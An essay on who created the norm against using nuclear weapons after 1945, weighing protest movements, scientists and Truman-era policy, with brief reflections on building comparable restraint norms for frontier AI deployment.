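# Who creates norms of restraint on dangerous technologies: the case of nuclear non-use and the prospects for AI

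## What a restraint norm is, and what happened after 1945

The United States dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 and another on Nagasaki three days later. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since. Many scholars attribute part of this record to a norm, a shared belief that using such weapons is wrong, but they disagree about who created it. Some credit scientists and protesters. Others credit US presidents, Soviet propaganda, or the states that became independent of colonial rule after 1945. Another view is that nobody created the norm and it grew out of habit. The answer matters for artificial intelligence because some people want to build a comparable norm against using certain AI capabilities.

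Senior American officials in the 1950s wrongly expected nuclear weapons to become accepted as conventional. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald collects their forecasts in *Stigmatizing the Bomb* (2005). General James Gavin, who promoted battlefield nuclear weapons inside the army, wrote in 1958 that they would become conventional because of their cost, effectiveness and ease of handling. Admiral Arthur Radford, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought in 1956 that the world would accept their use "just as soon as people could lay their hands upon them". Secretary of State John Foster Dulles told President Eisenhower's National Security Council in 1957 that nuclear weapons would inevitably come to be seen as conventional.

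Precedent supported them. Tannenwald points out in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007) that armies rarely leave a weapon unused in the next war once it has worked in the last. The Eisenhower administration ran a campaign of "conventionalization" to persuade allies and voters that small nuclear weapons were ordinary munitions, but the campaign had failed by the end of the 1950s. Arsenals kept growing, peaking at nearly 70,000 weapons in the 1980s, yet nobody fired one at an enemy.

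### Norm, taboo and non-use

According to Finnemore and Sikkink's *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998), most scholars of international relations agree that a norm sets a standard of "appropriate behavior" for a particular kind of actor, such as a state or a soldier. People who share a norm disapprove of those who break it, so a rule that carries no moral judgement is not a norm. A restraint norm is a shared belief that actors ought not to make certain uses of a technology they have or could have. It need not forbid anyone to own the technology.

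The nuclear taboo is Tannenwald's name for the belief that the first use of nuclear weapons is prohibited. Nuclear retaliation for a nuclear attack would not break it. The taboo is not a law. In 1996 the World Court found the use of nuclear weapons "generally" unlawful, but could not reach a definite conclusion about their use by a state whose survival was at stake. The taboo also coexists with legal possession, since the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty of 1968 allows five states to keep their arsenals pending complete disarmament.

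Tannenwald uses the word "taboo" anyway, for two reasons. First, the prohibition has a boundary so clear that everyone can tell whether someone has crossed it, and people dread what would follow if someone did. Second, the people concerned used the word themselves. At a National Security Council meeting in March 1953, Eisenhower and Dulles agreed that the "tabu" on atomic weapons would have to be destroyed (National Security Council 1953). They can hardly have meant a long-standing habit, because the bombing of Nagasaki was less than eight years in the past, and they plainly did not approve of the taboo.

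Non-use is the fact that no nuclear weapon has been used in war since Nagasaki, whatever the reason. It can result from military calculation rather than a norm, as the Korean War shows. The United States fought there from 1950 to 1953 against two enemies without nuclear weapons, and never used its own. Paul Nitze, who ran policy planning at the State Department, told a meeting with the Joint Chiefs that there was "no unshakeable policy barrier" to using them, and that the decision depended on whether the advantages outweighed the disadvantages. The bomb's military value was in doubt because the enemy had dug in along a front of 150 miles, and recent tests had shown that well-entrenched men could survive very close to an explosion. Eisenhower also conceded that Korea offered few good tactical targets, though he thought the bomb worth using if it brought a substantial victory. At another session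 of the National Security Council, he suggested that it might be cheaper than shelling the dugouts with conventional ammunition.

Even so, Korea is not clear evidence against a norm. At the March 1953 meeting, Dulles admitted that world opinion ruled out using an atomic bomb for the time being, and Eisenhower worried about allies who expected to become the battleground in a larger war. Poor targets, nervous allies and public revulsion were all reasons not to use the bomb, so the outcome cannot show which of them prevented its use. The same problem applies to the whole period since 1945. Fear of retaliation, luck and the absence of any war between the great powers would each produce non-use too, and some scholars doubt that the taboo has restrained anyone.

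A norm can also exist while a government acts against it. Finnemore and Sikkink give the example of land mines in Korea, which the United States kept using in the 1990s while repeatedly explaining why it had to. Without an emerging norm against mines, it would have had nothing to explain. Researchers usually detect norms this way, by looking for the justifications, excuses and embarrassment that surround an act, and they treat the act itself as a separate matter.

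Broadly, a person or a state may act because of the consequences they expect, or because they think an action is appropriate for the kind of person or state they are. The political scientists James March and Johan Olsen call the second kind of reasoning a "logic of appropriateness". A rough test for it is whether the restraint would continue if abandoning it had no bad consequences.

Dulles's restraint would not have survived a shift in world opinion. In May 1957 he told the National Security Council that if the United States used nuclear weapons in a local war, the world would see it as a "ruthless military power", as it had once seen Germany. He expected opinion to shift as the weapons became smaller and more selective, and he was content to wait. He also told the council that Konrad Adenauer, the West German chancellor, thought using such weapons was wrong, out of deep religious feeling.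 Dulles was calculating, but he had to take other people's moral objections into account. A norm can therefore restrain a politician who does not share it, if enough other people do.

Adenauer is a less clear example than Dulles suggested. Four years earlier General Matthew Ridgway, the army's chief of staff, had told the National Security Council (1953) that Adenauer would, in confidence, approve launching nuclear weapons from bases in Germany if war came. Leaders can think an act wrong and still plan for it, so records of what they said need careful handling, even though they are the best evidence there is on the nuclear norm.

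### How a norm spreads

Finnemore and Sikkink divide the life of a successful norm into emergence, cascade and internalization. During emergence, people or groups called norm entrepreneurs try to persuade others to accept a new norm. Their example is Henry Dunant, a Genevan banker who saw the battle of Solferino in 1859 and helped to found what became the International Committee of the Red Cross. Commanders at the time treated captured doctors and medical supplies as spoils of war. Dunant and his colleagues had to convince them that they could spare the wounded and still win.

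At this point, a norm entrepreneur needs an organization to speak from and a way of describing the problem that makes an accepted practice look wrong. Behaving politely may hinder the effort. Campaigners for women's suffrage broke windows and chained themselves to fences because they were attacking the existing standard of proper behaviour.

A norm reaches a tipping point when enough states have adopted it. Finnemore and Sikkink find that this rarely happens before about a third of all states have done so. It took from 1848 to 1930 for twenty states to adopt women's suffrage, and then some forty-eight more adopted it in the next twenty years. It also matters which states adopt a norm, because some are "critical", meaning that the norm cannot achieve its purpose without them. A ban on land mines gains little from the support of a country that neither makes nor lays them, but it gained a good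 deal in 1997, when France and Britain, which both made them, came out in support. Scholars have no theory of why tipping happens where it does, and the one-third figure comes from a handful of cases.

In the cascade that follows, governments adopt the norm even when nobody at home demands it. They do so because other governments praise or censure them, and because they want to look legitimate, fit in and think well of themselves. Entrepreneurs now spend less effort on persuading governments and more on checking whether they comply. After the first Geneva Convention, the Red Cross helped states teach their soldiers the new rules, and collected and published reports of violations.

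A norm is internalized when people stop arguing about it. Hardly anyone now debates whether medics deserve protection in war. At this stage, professional training, law and routine largely take over from norm entrepreneurs. Internalized norms are powerful but hard to see, because nobody needs to defend them. Many norms never get this far. The temperance movement, for example, shared many of its organizers with the suffrage campaign but never reached a tipping point.

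The nuclear case does not fit this scheme well. The critical states are those with nuclear weapons, and they have always been a small minority, so a third of the world's states could adopt the norm without any of them. Tannenwald shows that the United States resisted a ban on use for decades while not using nuclear weapons. A better sign of a cascade is therefore a change in how nuclear-armed governments plan and argue. Tannenwald places that change after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Before the crisis, the taboo was tentative and competed with alternatives such as conventionalization. Afterwards, treaties and US government routines began to incorporate it.

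### Four routes to the taboo

Tannenwald describes four pathways by which the taboo could have developed, and most rival accounts of who created the taboo start from one of them.

In the bottom-up account, pressure comes from campaigners, often helped by international organizations, who make a weapon a public issue and hold governments accountable for it. If this account is right, the records should show leaders giving way to public opinion they did not share, much as Dulles did in 1957.

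In normative power politics, states compete through moral argument. One government uses it to discredit a weapon that gives its rival an advantage, and the rival defends the weapon's reputation, whether or not either side is sincere. The Soviet Union had a larger conventional army than the United States and depended less on nuclear weapons, so it stood to gain from a stigma on them.

Individual decision-makers may refrain from using a weapon out of conscience, or because they come to think it useless, and their choices set a pattern for their successors. A norm that forms this way depends a lot on chance. Tannenwald suggests that if Eisenhower had been president before Truman, the taboo might have developed quite differently or never have appeared.

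Repeated non-use can create a norm without anyone setting out to do so. Each crisis that passes without a nuclear strike adds to a convention, and in time people feel bound by it, as they do by custom in international law. The original reasons for non-use can be unprincipled, such as a shortage of bombs or targets. In 1953, the new Joint Chiefs worried that non-use in Korea had set a precedent.

These routes can all operate at once, and Tannenwald thinks they did, though she stresses the antinuclear movement, non-nuclear states and Cold War rivalry. The disagreement is over how much each route mattered and who acted first. Non-nuclear governments, including the postcolonial states, don't fit neatly into any one route. They acted partly through the United Nations, which counts here as pressure from society, and partly as states with their own interests. Because they have no separate route,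 their influence is easy to underestimate.

The order of events matters to all of these accounts.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 1945 | The United States bombs Hiroshima and Nagasaki |
| January 1946 | The UN General Assembly's first resolution seeks the elimination of atomic weapons |
| 1950 | The communist-led World Peace Council launches the Stockholm petition to ban the bomb |
| October 1953 | Eisenhower approves a policy treating nuclear weapons "as available for use as other munitions" |
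| 1954 | Fallout from a US hydrogen bomb test sets off protest in many countries |
| November 1961 | The General Assembly condemns the use of nuclear weapons as a crime against humanity |
| October 1962 | The Cuban missile crisis |
| July 1996 | The World Court gives its advisory opinion on nuclear weapons |
| January 2021 | A UN treaty banning nuclear weapons enters into force without any nuclear-armed state |
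| December 2026 | Non-use has lasted more than 81 years |

### Why the maker matters, for bombs and for AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Deployment means putting a model to use, whether by releasing it publicly, offering it to selected customers or using it inside the company that built it. Use inside the company has no good nuclear counterpart, because breaking the nuclear taboo would be, in Tannenwald's words, "a very public event", whereas a company can run a model internally without outsiders knowing.

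Security scholars have commonly assumed that powerful states create international norms to suit themselves. Tannenwald offers the nuclear taboo as a counterexample, since it grew partly against the wishes of the world's strongest state. If that is right, people outside the leading AI companies and governments have some reason to think their efforts could make a difference. If presidents created the norm, those people would do better to focus on the few who make the decisions. If it came from Soviet self-interest, a norm on AI may not emerge until some power sees an advantage in discrediting a rival's systems.

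The explanation least encouraging for AI is that nobody created the norm and it grew out of habit. Habits take time to form, and there was time with nuclear weapons because they were hard to build and spread slowly, which Tannenwald counts among the reasons the taboo could take root. AI companies put new models to use within months of building them, so a habit of leaving a capability unused would have to begin with someone deciding to hold one back.

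## The case for scientists and the protest movement

Scientists warned against using the atomic bomb before the first one was dropped, but for ten years they had almost no effect. Then fallout from hydrogen bomb tests began to reach people who had never thought about nuclear strategy. Within a decade of the worst test accident, three governments had agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere, and most Americans opposed using nuclear weapons first. The best case for the bottom-up account rests on this sequence. Scientists could not create a norm by advising governments, but they gave a mass movement the facts it needed to create one.

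### Appeals to governments, 1944–46

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr escaped from occupied Denmark in 1943 and soon learned how far the American bomb project had advanced. He expected an arms race with the Soviet Union after the war. In a July 1944 memorandum quoted by the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, he warned that "any temporary advantage, however great, may be outweighed by a perpetual menace". Bohr wanted Roosevelt to approach Stalin before the bomb was ready and propose joint control of atomic energy. In return, every state would have to open up any work that might threaten the others.

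J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, described what followed in lectures that The New York Review of Books later printed. Bohr met Churchill in the spring of 1944, but Churchill and his science adviser bickered and Bohr could hardly speak. Bohr's long talk with Roosevelt in August went much better. But in September, Roosevelt and Churchill agreed in writing not to tell the world about the project. They also ordered enquiries to make sure Bohr leaked nothing, "particularly to the Russians", according to the text in Atomic Archive's *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal*.

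Oppenheimer thought Churchill and Roosevelt had misread Bohr, who had proposed approaching Stalin confidentially, without a public announcement. But Churchill probably objected to more than publicity. The physicist Frank von Hippel, in *Not just Oppenheimer* (2024), reports that Churchill was especially angry at the idea that Western and Soviet scientists might prepare the ground, and told his adviser that Bohr "ought to be confined". Because the project was secret, Bohr could not appeal to the public when the two leaders refused.

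In June 1945, seven scientists at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory advised against a surprise atomic attack on Japan in *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945). Their chairman, James Franck, had worked on poison gas for Germany in the First World War. The report proposed exploding a bomb in a desert or on a barren island in front of representatives of the United Nations, so that America could tell the world, "You see what weapon we had but did not use." The scientists thought a surprise attack would destroy the trust needed for any later agreement to control nuclear weapons. They also argued that if agreement was impossible, an arms race would start the morning after the bomb was first revealed, so the United States should delay revealing it to extend its lead.

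Franck and colleagues also compared the bomb with poison gas. The United States had large stocks of gas, but polls suggested that Americans would disapprove of using it even to shorten the war with Japan. The committee did not think gas any crueller than high explosive, and attributed the public's stronger aversion to it to "some irrational element in mass psychology". But it saw that people might come to feel the same way about atomic bombs once they knew what the bombs did. Gas was a good precedent because, as Tannenwald points out, it was the first weapon that armies had used successfully in one war and left unused in the next.

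Franck took the report to Washington, where an aide to Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, told him falsely that Stimson was out of town. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017) adds that the laboratory's director, Arthur Compton, attached a note complaining that the committee had ignored the lives the bomb would save. Stimson's advisory committee had already recommended using the bomb without warning. Its four scientific advisers, including Oppenheimer and Compton, then reported that they could think of no demonstration likely to end the war. Von Hippel objects that officials had asked them the wrong question. Franck's committee worried mainly about what the Soviet Union would conclude from a surprise attack, which nobody had asked the advisers about.

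Leo Szilard, a physicist on Franck's committee, drafted a petition dated 3 July that asked President Truman not to use atomic bombs in the current phase of the war. After 59 people in Chicago signed it, he softened it to attract more support. He and 69 colleagues signed the final version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), which accepted that atomic attacks might be effective but asked Truman not to use the bombs unless Japan had seen the surrender terms in detail and refused them. Another 67 people signed at the uranium plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee.

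Truman never saw the petition. General Leslie Groves, the project's military head, insisted that it go through official channels and then held it until August, when Stimson's assistant filed it away. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016) also describes how Oppenheimer talked the physicist Edward Teller out of circulating it at Los Alamos. Secrecy also limited the number of signatures, since many people on the project did not know they were making a bomb.

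Even the scientists who knew about the bomb had no taboo against using it. Atomic Archive's *Unexpected Opposition* gives some of the results of Groves's poll of the Chicago laboratory. Only 15 per cent wanted the bomb used in the most effective military way, but the largest group, 46 per cent, favoured a military demonstration in Japan, followed by a new chance to surrender before full use.

The public was even less troubled. Soon after the war, about 86 per cent of Americans polled approved of the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Franck's committee had predicted disapproval if people understood the bomb's effects, but officials were making sure that they did not. Tannenwald describes a sustained effort by Groves and the War Department to play down radiation sickness, apparently because they feared comparisons with poison gas. In 1946 Harvey Bundy, Stimson's former assistant, wrote that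 the plan had been to drop the bomb from a height that would limit radioactive poisoning, so that nobody could accuse the United States of using poison gas. The historian Barton Bernstein doubts this, because officials had hardly thought about radioactivity before Hiroshima. If he is right, Bundy's claim is better evidence of what worried officials after the bombing than of what they had planned before it.

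Once the bomb was public knowledge, scientists could campaign openly, and they had some success at home. They helped stall a bill that might have put even academic nuclear research under military secrecy, and Congress created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission instead. Their international plans were more ambitious. According to the magazine Inkstick, four scientists at Oak Ridge wrote to 154 prominent people about setting up a world government and received more than 100 replies.

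The most serious plan for international control came from a group of consultants led by Oppenheimer, for a State Department committee under Dean Acheson. As Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) describe it in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, a UN authority would own the world's uranium and other nuclear raw materials, run every plant with a military use, and license the harmless ones. It would spread its own plants across several countries, so that no single state would hold them all if the scheme collapsed. The United States would hand over its bombs in stages.

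Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the American proposal to the United Nations in June 1946, made changes to it that the Soviet Union was bound to dislike. His version would have abolished the Security Council veto in atomic matters and threatened violators with swift punishment, possibly including atomic attack. It also called for a survey of Soviet resources at the start, before the United States had given up much. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied with a plan to keep the veto and destroy all atomic weapons within three months, at a time when only the United States had any. In December ten countries voted for the Baruch Plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which was generally understood as a veto.

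Zaidi and Dafoe think the talks would have failed whatever Baruch did. The two powers had conflicting interests around the world, distrust had been growing since early 1945, and by mid-1946 both were negotiating mainly for propaganda. The scientists' influence then faded along with public interest. After the physicist Klaus Fuchs confessed in 1950 to passing bomb secrets to the Soviet Union, the FBI closely watched scientists who favoured arms control.

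Most of these early campaigners were not asking for a norm against use. Bohr and Oppenheimer's group wanted joint control of the technology, which required rival states to give up secrets and some sovereignty. A belief that first use is wrong requires neither and can spread without governments' consent, but it needs a public that cares, and no such public existed in 1946.

### From fallout to the test ban

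In March 1954 the United States exploded a 15-megaton hydrogen bomb, code-named Bravo, at Bikini atoll in the Pacific. The wind blew the fallout in a direction nobody had predicted, onto the inhabited atoll of Rongelap and a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*. American officials hushed up what had happened to the islanders, many of whose children later developed thyroid tumours. But they could not hide what had happened to the boat's crew, who came home with a radioactive catch and severe radiation sickness, and one of whom died.

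Fallout from the tests spread far beyond the Pacific. Von Hippel explains that about half the radioactivity from the largest tests rose into the stratosphere and filtered down slowly over the whole world. Part of it was strontium-90, which has a half-life of about thirty years. The body absorbs strontium much as it absorbs calcium, so it collects in bones and teeth. By July 1953, scientists had found strontium-90 in animal bones and milk products. Volunteers in St. Louis collected 320,000 baby teeth, and the strontium in them was easy to measure. The chemist Linus Pauling and the Soviet physicist Andrei Sakharov estimated that another product of the tests, carbon-14, which lasts for thousands of years, would eventually cause millions of cases of serious illness.

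These findings gave people a personal stake that talk of a future arms race had not. Parents with no opinion on nuclear strategy could easily care whether milk was safe. The findings also gave people in countries without nuclear weapons a grievance against countries that had them. Because the American government was suppressing information about radiation, as Tannenwald notes, independent scientists and peace groups became a rival source of facts.

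Scientists used their standing in two ways, the first of which was to speak to the public. In 1955, shortly before his death, Albert Einstein endorsed a manifesto by the philosopher Bertrand Russell that called on scientists from all countries to meet and assess the danger. Pauling's petition against atmospheric testing followed in 1957, and 11,000 scientists signed it, according to von Hippel. A Senate subcommittee later summoned Pauling and asked whether communists had helped with the petition.

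The other was to talk privately to one another and to officials. In July 1957, scientists from both sides of the Cold War held the meeting that Russell had called for, in Pugwash, Nova Scotia. It grew into the Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs. The Pugwash leaders preferred low-key statements on technical questions to sweeping calls for peace, and over the following decades the conferences' working groups prepared much of the technical basis for arms control treaties. This was close to what Bohr had suggested in 1944. Pugwash was never a mass movement, though, and its influence on public attitudes to nuclear weapons was indirect at best.

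The mass movement began in Japan, where women started a petition after the *Lucky Dragon* came home. It gathered 32 million signatures, according to an editor's introduction to the historian Lawrence Wittner's *The Power of Protest* (2004). The organizers of the communist-led Stockholm petition of 1950 had claimed far more, but Western governments could dismiss it as Soviet propaganda. In August 1955 tens of thousands of people, most of them Japanese, attended a conference in Hiroshima against atomic and hydrogen bombs.

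In the United States, the magazine editor Norman Cousins helped found the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE). He had already worked on the issue with the missionary doctor Albert Schweitzer and with Jawaharlal Nehru, the Indian prime minister, who wanted tests to stop. SANE announced itself in November 1957 with a newspaper advertisement, signed by 48 prominent Americans, that called on all countries to suspend testing immediately. Britain's Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament (CND) followed within months. In February 1958 one of its leaders, Canon John Collins, told a meeting of 5,000 people that nuclear armament was perhaps "the supreme moral issue of our day". Other protesters sailed into testing zones or trespassed on weapons sites, and the voyages in particular attracted a lot of press coverage.

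The Soviet Union halted its own tests in 1958, and that October it joined the United States and Britain in a moratorium. In *Looking Back*, Wittner regards public concern as a key factor behind the moratorium. It lasted nearly three years, until the Soviet Union resumed testing at the end of August 1961 and the other two governments quickly did the same.

Cousins then became a go-between. He was due to visit Moscow in December 1962 for Pope John XXIII, and President Kennedy asked him to tell Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, that the United States wanted a test ban. Talks soon stalled over inspections. Khrushchev had persuaded his colleagues to accept two or three a year, believing this would satisfy Kennedy, and felt betrayed when Kennedy asked for more. In April 1963 Cousins spent six hours with Khrushchev and got him to accept that it was "an honest misunderstanding". Back in Washington,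 Cousins urged Kennedy to make a speech offering the Soviet Union a fresh start, and wrote a draft that Kennedy's speechwriter drew on. Kennedy gave the speech on 10 June. On 25 July negotiators agreed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, but not underground. The Senate approved it in September by 80 votes to 19.

### How opposition to tests became a belief about use

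A person could oppose nuclear tests because fallout contaminates milk and still be willing to use nuclear weapons against an invading Soviet army. The case for the movement therefore depends on some link between opposing tests and believing that nuclear weapons must not be used in war.

Radiation is the most convincing link between the movement and the norm of non-use. In Tannenwald's view, one of the movement's main achievements was to change how people saw the bomb, from a very large explosive to something more like a chemical or biological weapon. Franck's committee had noticed that people's revulsion at gas had little to do with how many it killed. Gas revolted them because it was a poison, and after 1954 they saw the bomb as one too. This was a serious problem for Eisenhower's conventionalization campaign, because a smaller bomb is still poisonous. Dulles evidently saw the difficulty,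 and argued in an October 1957 article that new weapons could confine their radiation, as well as their blast, largely to chosen targets.

The argument against nuclear tests also extends to nuclear war. Governments tested weapons in remote places, with precautions, and without meaning to hurt anyone. If that was still wrong because it poisoned strangers, deliberately exploding the same weapons near cities could hardly be right. Many campaigners made this connection themselves. SANE's advertisement described a halt to testing as "a place to begin on the larger question of armaments control", and CND's leaders saw their main task as making the moral case against nuclear war.

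In June 1955, fifteen months after Bravo, American intelligence analysts saw the two demands merging. They reported growing public pressure for disarmament and especially for "some means of ensuring that nuclear weapons will not be used in war". At about the same time, polls began to show that most Americans favoured a policy of no first use, and Tannenwald reports that this majority lasted. The 1963 treaty further distinguished nuclear weapons from other weapons, because states had never before banned the testing of a weapon.

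The protest movement of the later 1950s, however, came too late to have started the taboo. Eisenhower and Dulles were already complaining about one in 1953, the year before Bravo. American opinion turned against first use in the mid-1950s, before SANE, CND or Pauling's petition existed. News of Bravo and the hydrogen bomb could have caused that shift. Americans also had a selfish reason to oppose first use, since the Soviet Union was building its own hydrogen bombs and could retaliate. More plausibly, fallout and protest together prevented the government from talking the public out of the taboo.

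Events after 1963 also count against a close link. Testing continued underground, where it no longer put strontium in milk, and the protests dwindled. Peace Magazine's *How Disarmament Activists Saved the World from Nuclear War* says this happened because activists were exhausted, many thought the danger had passed, and the Vietnam War took up their energy. Still, if most protesters had objected chiefly to the weapons themselves, moving the explosions underground should not have satisfied so many of them. The taboo grew stronger in these years, with far fewer people campaigning for it. Either it was already established enough to last without them, or something else was sustaining it.

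### Did the movement change what governments did?

Wittner makes the strongest claim for the movement. He compares a history of nuclear restraint that leaves it out to a history of civil rights laws that leaves out the civil rights movement. He argues that governments left to themselves drift towards nuclear weapons and nuclear war, and that only popular pressure has turned them back. His best evidence comes from officials who had no reason to flatter protesters. Dulles wrote that the United States could not resist the pressure for arms limitation without losing the goodwill of its allies and the support of much of its own people. In November 1961 Kennedy doubted that, "for domestic political reasons", he could ever test in Nevada again. His science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, gave most of the credit for the 1963 treaty to SANE and Women Strike for Peace. Kennedy's national security adviser,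 McGeorge Bundy, said that world opinion was mainly responsible.

Western governments behaved as if the movement mattered. They put peace groups under surveillance, tried to disrupt Pugwash meetings and spread reassuring information about nuclear weapons, some of which they knew to be false.

Realists, who explain international politics by power and national interest, would expect governments to have had their own reasons for restraint, and the test ban offers plenty of evidence for this view. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had frightened both leaders, and Wittner himself says that it gave the talks new impetus. The treaty also demanded little of the three governments, since they could go on developing weapons through underground tests and it did not limit their arsenals. The number of nuclear weapons in the world had risen from more than 100 in 1949 to more than 10,000 by 1959,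 and the movement's growth in the later 1950s had not stopped the increase.

The Soviet Union is the hardest case for Wittner, because Khrushchev did not have to answer to voters or tolerate marches. When Sakharov told him in 1961 that most of the planned tests were unnecessary, Khrushchev replied that he would be "a jellyfish" if he listened to such people, and the tests went ahead. Two years later he agreed to a test ban, but there is no sign that Soviet scientists had changed his mind. Von Hippel and Wittner can both point to Mikhail Gorbachev, since his foreign minister traced Gorbachev's "new thinking" to the Russell–Einstein manifesto. But Gorbachev took power in 1985, too late to explain how the taboo began.

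Neither public protest nor the governments' shared interest explains the test ban alone. The missile crisis gave Kennedy and Khrushchev a reason to agree on something, but not specifically on a ban on atmospheric tests. Years of protest about fallout had made that ban the leading option and popular enough to pass the Senate easily. Public pressure without a shared interest had produced only the moratorium, which ended as soon as one government wanted to test again.

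As with fallout, expert advice in the later dispute over missile defence had little effect until ordinary people felt that the weapons threatened their own homes. In 1967 President Johnson decided to build a defence against ballistic missiles, although his science advisers told him that the Soviet Union could easily defeat it. Residents rebelled when the Defense Department then announced that it would base the nuclear-armed interceptors in the suburbs of Boston, Chicago and other big cities. Two senior government advisers, Richard Garwin and Hans Bethe, published the technical objections in *Scientific American*, and members of Congress who were hearing from angry constituents now had a reason to read them. The Senate approved money for the first two sites only on the vice president's casting vote, and in 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to strict limits on such defences.

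The evidence so far concerns tests, missiles and treaties. Wittner counts them all as nuclear restraint, but a government can stop testing a weapon and still be ready to use it. His evidence about use is thinner, and the best of it comes from Vietnam. Bundy recalled that no president who used the bomb there could have hoped for "understanding and support from his own countrymen". Richard Nixon wrote that using it, or bombing North Vietnam's dikes, would have caused an uproar at home and abroad that would have damaged American foreign policy everywhere. Both men were looking back, and Nixon may have wanted to blame the public for a war he did not win. If their accounts are true, public opinion restrained presidents in the 1960s and 1970s. But the public they feared was much larger than the movement, and most of it had turned against first use before the marches began.

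## The case for presidents and their officials

Eisenhower and Dulles complained about a "tabu" on atomic weapons in March 1953, a year before the fallout protests, so something else had already begun to set the bomb apart. One possibility is the behaviour of the few people who could have used it. Harry Truman could have ordered its use until January 1953, including during the Soviet blockade of Berlin and most of the Korean War, but he never did so after Nagasaki. If he and his officials created the norm, they did so mainly through what they declined to do and the procedures they left to their successors.

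### The order to stop

The army's order of 25 July 1945 for atomic attacks on Japan set no limit on their number. After the first bomb, crews were to drop more on the listed cities "as soon as made ready". That arrangement ended on 10 August, the day after Nagasaki, according to *Groves to Marshall on third atomic bomb (with reply)* (Wellerstein and Kelly, 2018). General Groves told General George Marshall, the army's chief of staff, that another bomb might be ready by 17 or 18 August. Marshall replied that nobody was to release it "without express authority from the President". The same day, Truman told his cabinet that he had stopped the atomic bombing. According to the diary of Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, Truman found the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people "too horrible" and disliked killing "all those kids".

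From 10 August 1945, the generals needed special permission from the president to use an atomic bomb. They had needed none for the firebombing of Tokyo in March, which killed between 80,000 and 100,000 people, at least as many as died immediately at Hiroshima.

It is less clear how firm the halt was, or whether it was all Truman's doing. According to Groves's records, cited by the Marshall Foundation (2023), he recommended delaying shipment of the third bomb to give Japan time to surrender, and agreed with Marshall to wait until noon on 13 August. The historian Alex Wellerstein, in *The Most Awful Responsibility* (2025), rejects Groves's later attempts to take credit, because records from the time show Groves doing all he could to get the next bomb ready.

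Truman had not ruled out a third attack either. On 14 August, a few hours before the Japanese surrender arrived, he told a British diplomat "sadly" that he had "no alternative" but to order an atomic bomb dropped on Tokyo. A commentary with the National Security Archive's *Washington Embassy Telegram 5599 to Foreign Office, 14 August 1945, Top Secret* (2017) calls such an attack gratuitous, since fire had already destroyed the centre of the city, and adds that Truman may not have known that no bomb would be available for another week. According to National Geographic (2020), the United States would very likely have dropped a third bomb, and several more, if the war had gone on a few days longer. In August 1945, then, Truman did not think another atomic attack was forbidden, only that the decision should be his alone.

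### Custody and sole authority

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 put a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, in charge of both military and peaceful nuclear work. On 31 December 1946, Truman signed an executive order, reprinted by PocketLaw, that transferred "all atomic weapons and parts thereof" to the commission. This left the armed forces without any atomic bombs, although they were planning to use them in the next war. The president could direct the commission to return some weapons to the armed forces, but, as The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946* points out, the act contains nothing about who may order their use.

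The military wanted the bombs back, and pressed harder after communists took power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948. On 21 July, a few weeks into the Berlin blockade, Defense Secretary James Forrestal formally asked Truman to give the military the whole stockpile. He argued that divided control could be disastrous in a surprise attack, and that soldiers could not use a weapon well if they had never handled it. Stuart Symington, the secretary of the air force, compared the bomb to manufactured goods, which a company improves by sending out salesmen and listening to customers' complaints.

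Truman was not persuaded. "You have got to understand that this isn't a military weapon," he said. It wiped out "women and children and unarmed people", so the government had to treat it "differently from rifles and cannon and ordinary things like that". Kenneth Royall, the secretary of the army, complained that 98 per cent of the money for atomic energy was being spent on weapons, which made no sense if nobody was going to use them. Wellerstein recounts that two days later Truman told his cabinet that the civilians would keep the bombs.

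These quotations come from David Lilienthal, the commission's chairman, who was a party to the dispute and admired what he heard. However, he writes at the start of his notes, the National Security Archive's *Meeting with the President* (1948), that he began dictating them as soon as he returned to his office.

Royall had raised a more basic question in May. The military assumed that it would use atomic bombs in the next war, but he had heard that some people questioned this on moral grounds, and nobody had settled who could give the order. The National Security Council answered with a paper called NSC-30, which Truman tacitly approved that September. It was the first official document to reserve the decision to the president. NSC-30 also called for the military to keep planning for atomic war and refused to renounce the bomb, because even a doubt about American willingness to use it might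 tempt the Soviet Union to attack. Days later Truman told military leaders that he prayed he would never have to make the decision, but that nobody should doubt he would if necessary.

Tannenwald argues that people begin to stigmatize a weapon by putting it in a separate category from otherwise similar weapons. Truman's rules did this in practice. A general who wanted to use ordinary bombs already had them and could give the order himself. To use an atomic bomb, he had to persuade the president, and then civilians had to hand it over. Neither rule made it wrong to use the bomb, but together they put the burden of justification on anyone who wanted to use it.

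### What Truman thought he had approved

Wellerstein traces all this to a misunderstanding. In July 1945 Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, asked Truman to support him in keeping Kyoto, Japan's old capital, off the target list. Truman wrote in his journal on 25 July that the target would be "a purely military one" and that he had told Stimson to aim at soldiers and sailors, "not women and children". Wellerstein thinks Truman meant this and believed he had chosen a military base over a city, whereas most scholars have assumed he knew the target was not purely military.

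On this reading, Truman found out on 8 August that Hiroshima was a city full of civilians. By then the second attack was already under way, and nobody had warned him. A telegram Stimson showed him on 24 July may have added to the confusion. It gave dates for two bombs of the "tested type", around 6 and 24 August, but did not mention the untested uranium bomb that would be ready at nearly the same time as the first of these. The order to stop was therefore Truman's first properly informed decision about the bomb, and Wellerstein, in *What You May Not Know About Truman*, thinks he gave it partly because he feared he had lost control of the bomb. His horror lasted for the rest of his presidency and led him to keep the bomb from the military and out of later conflicts.

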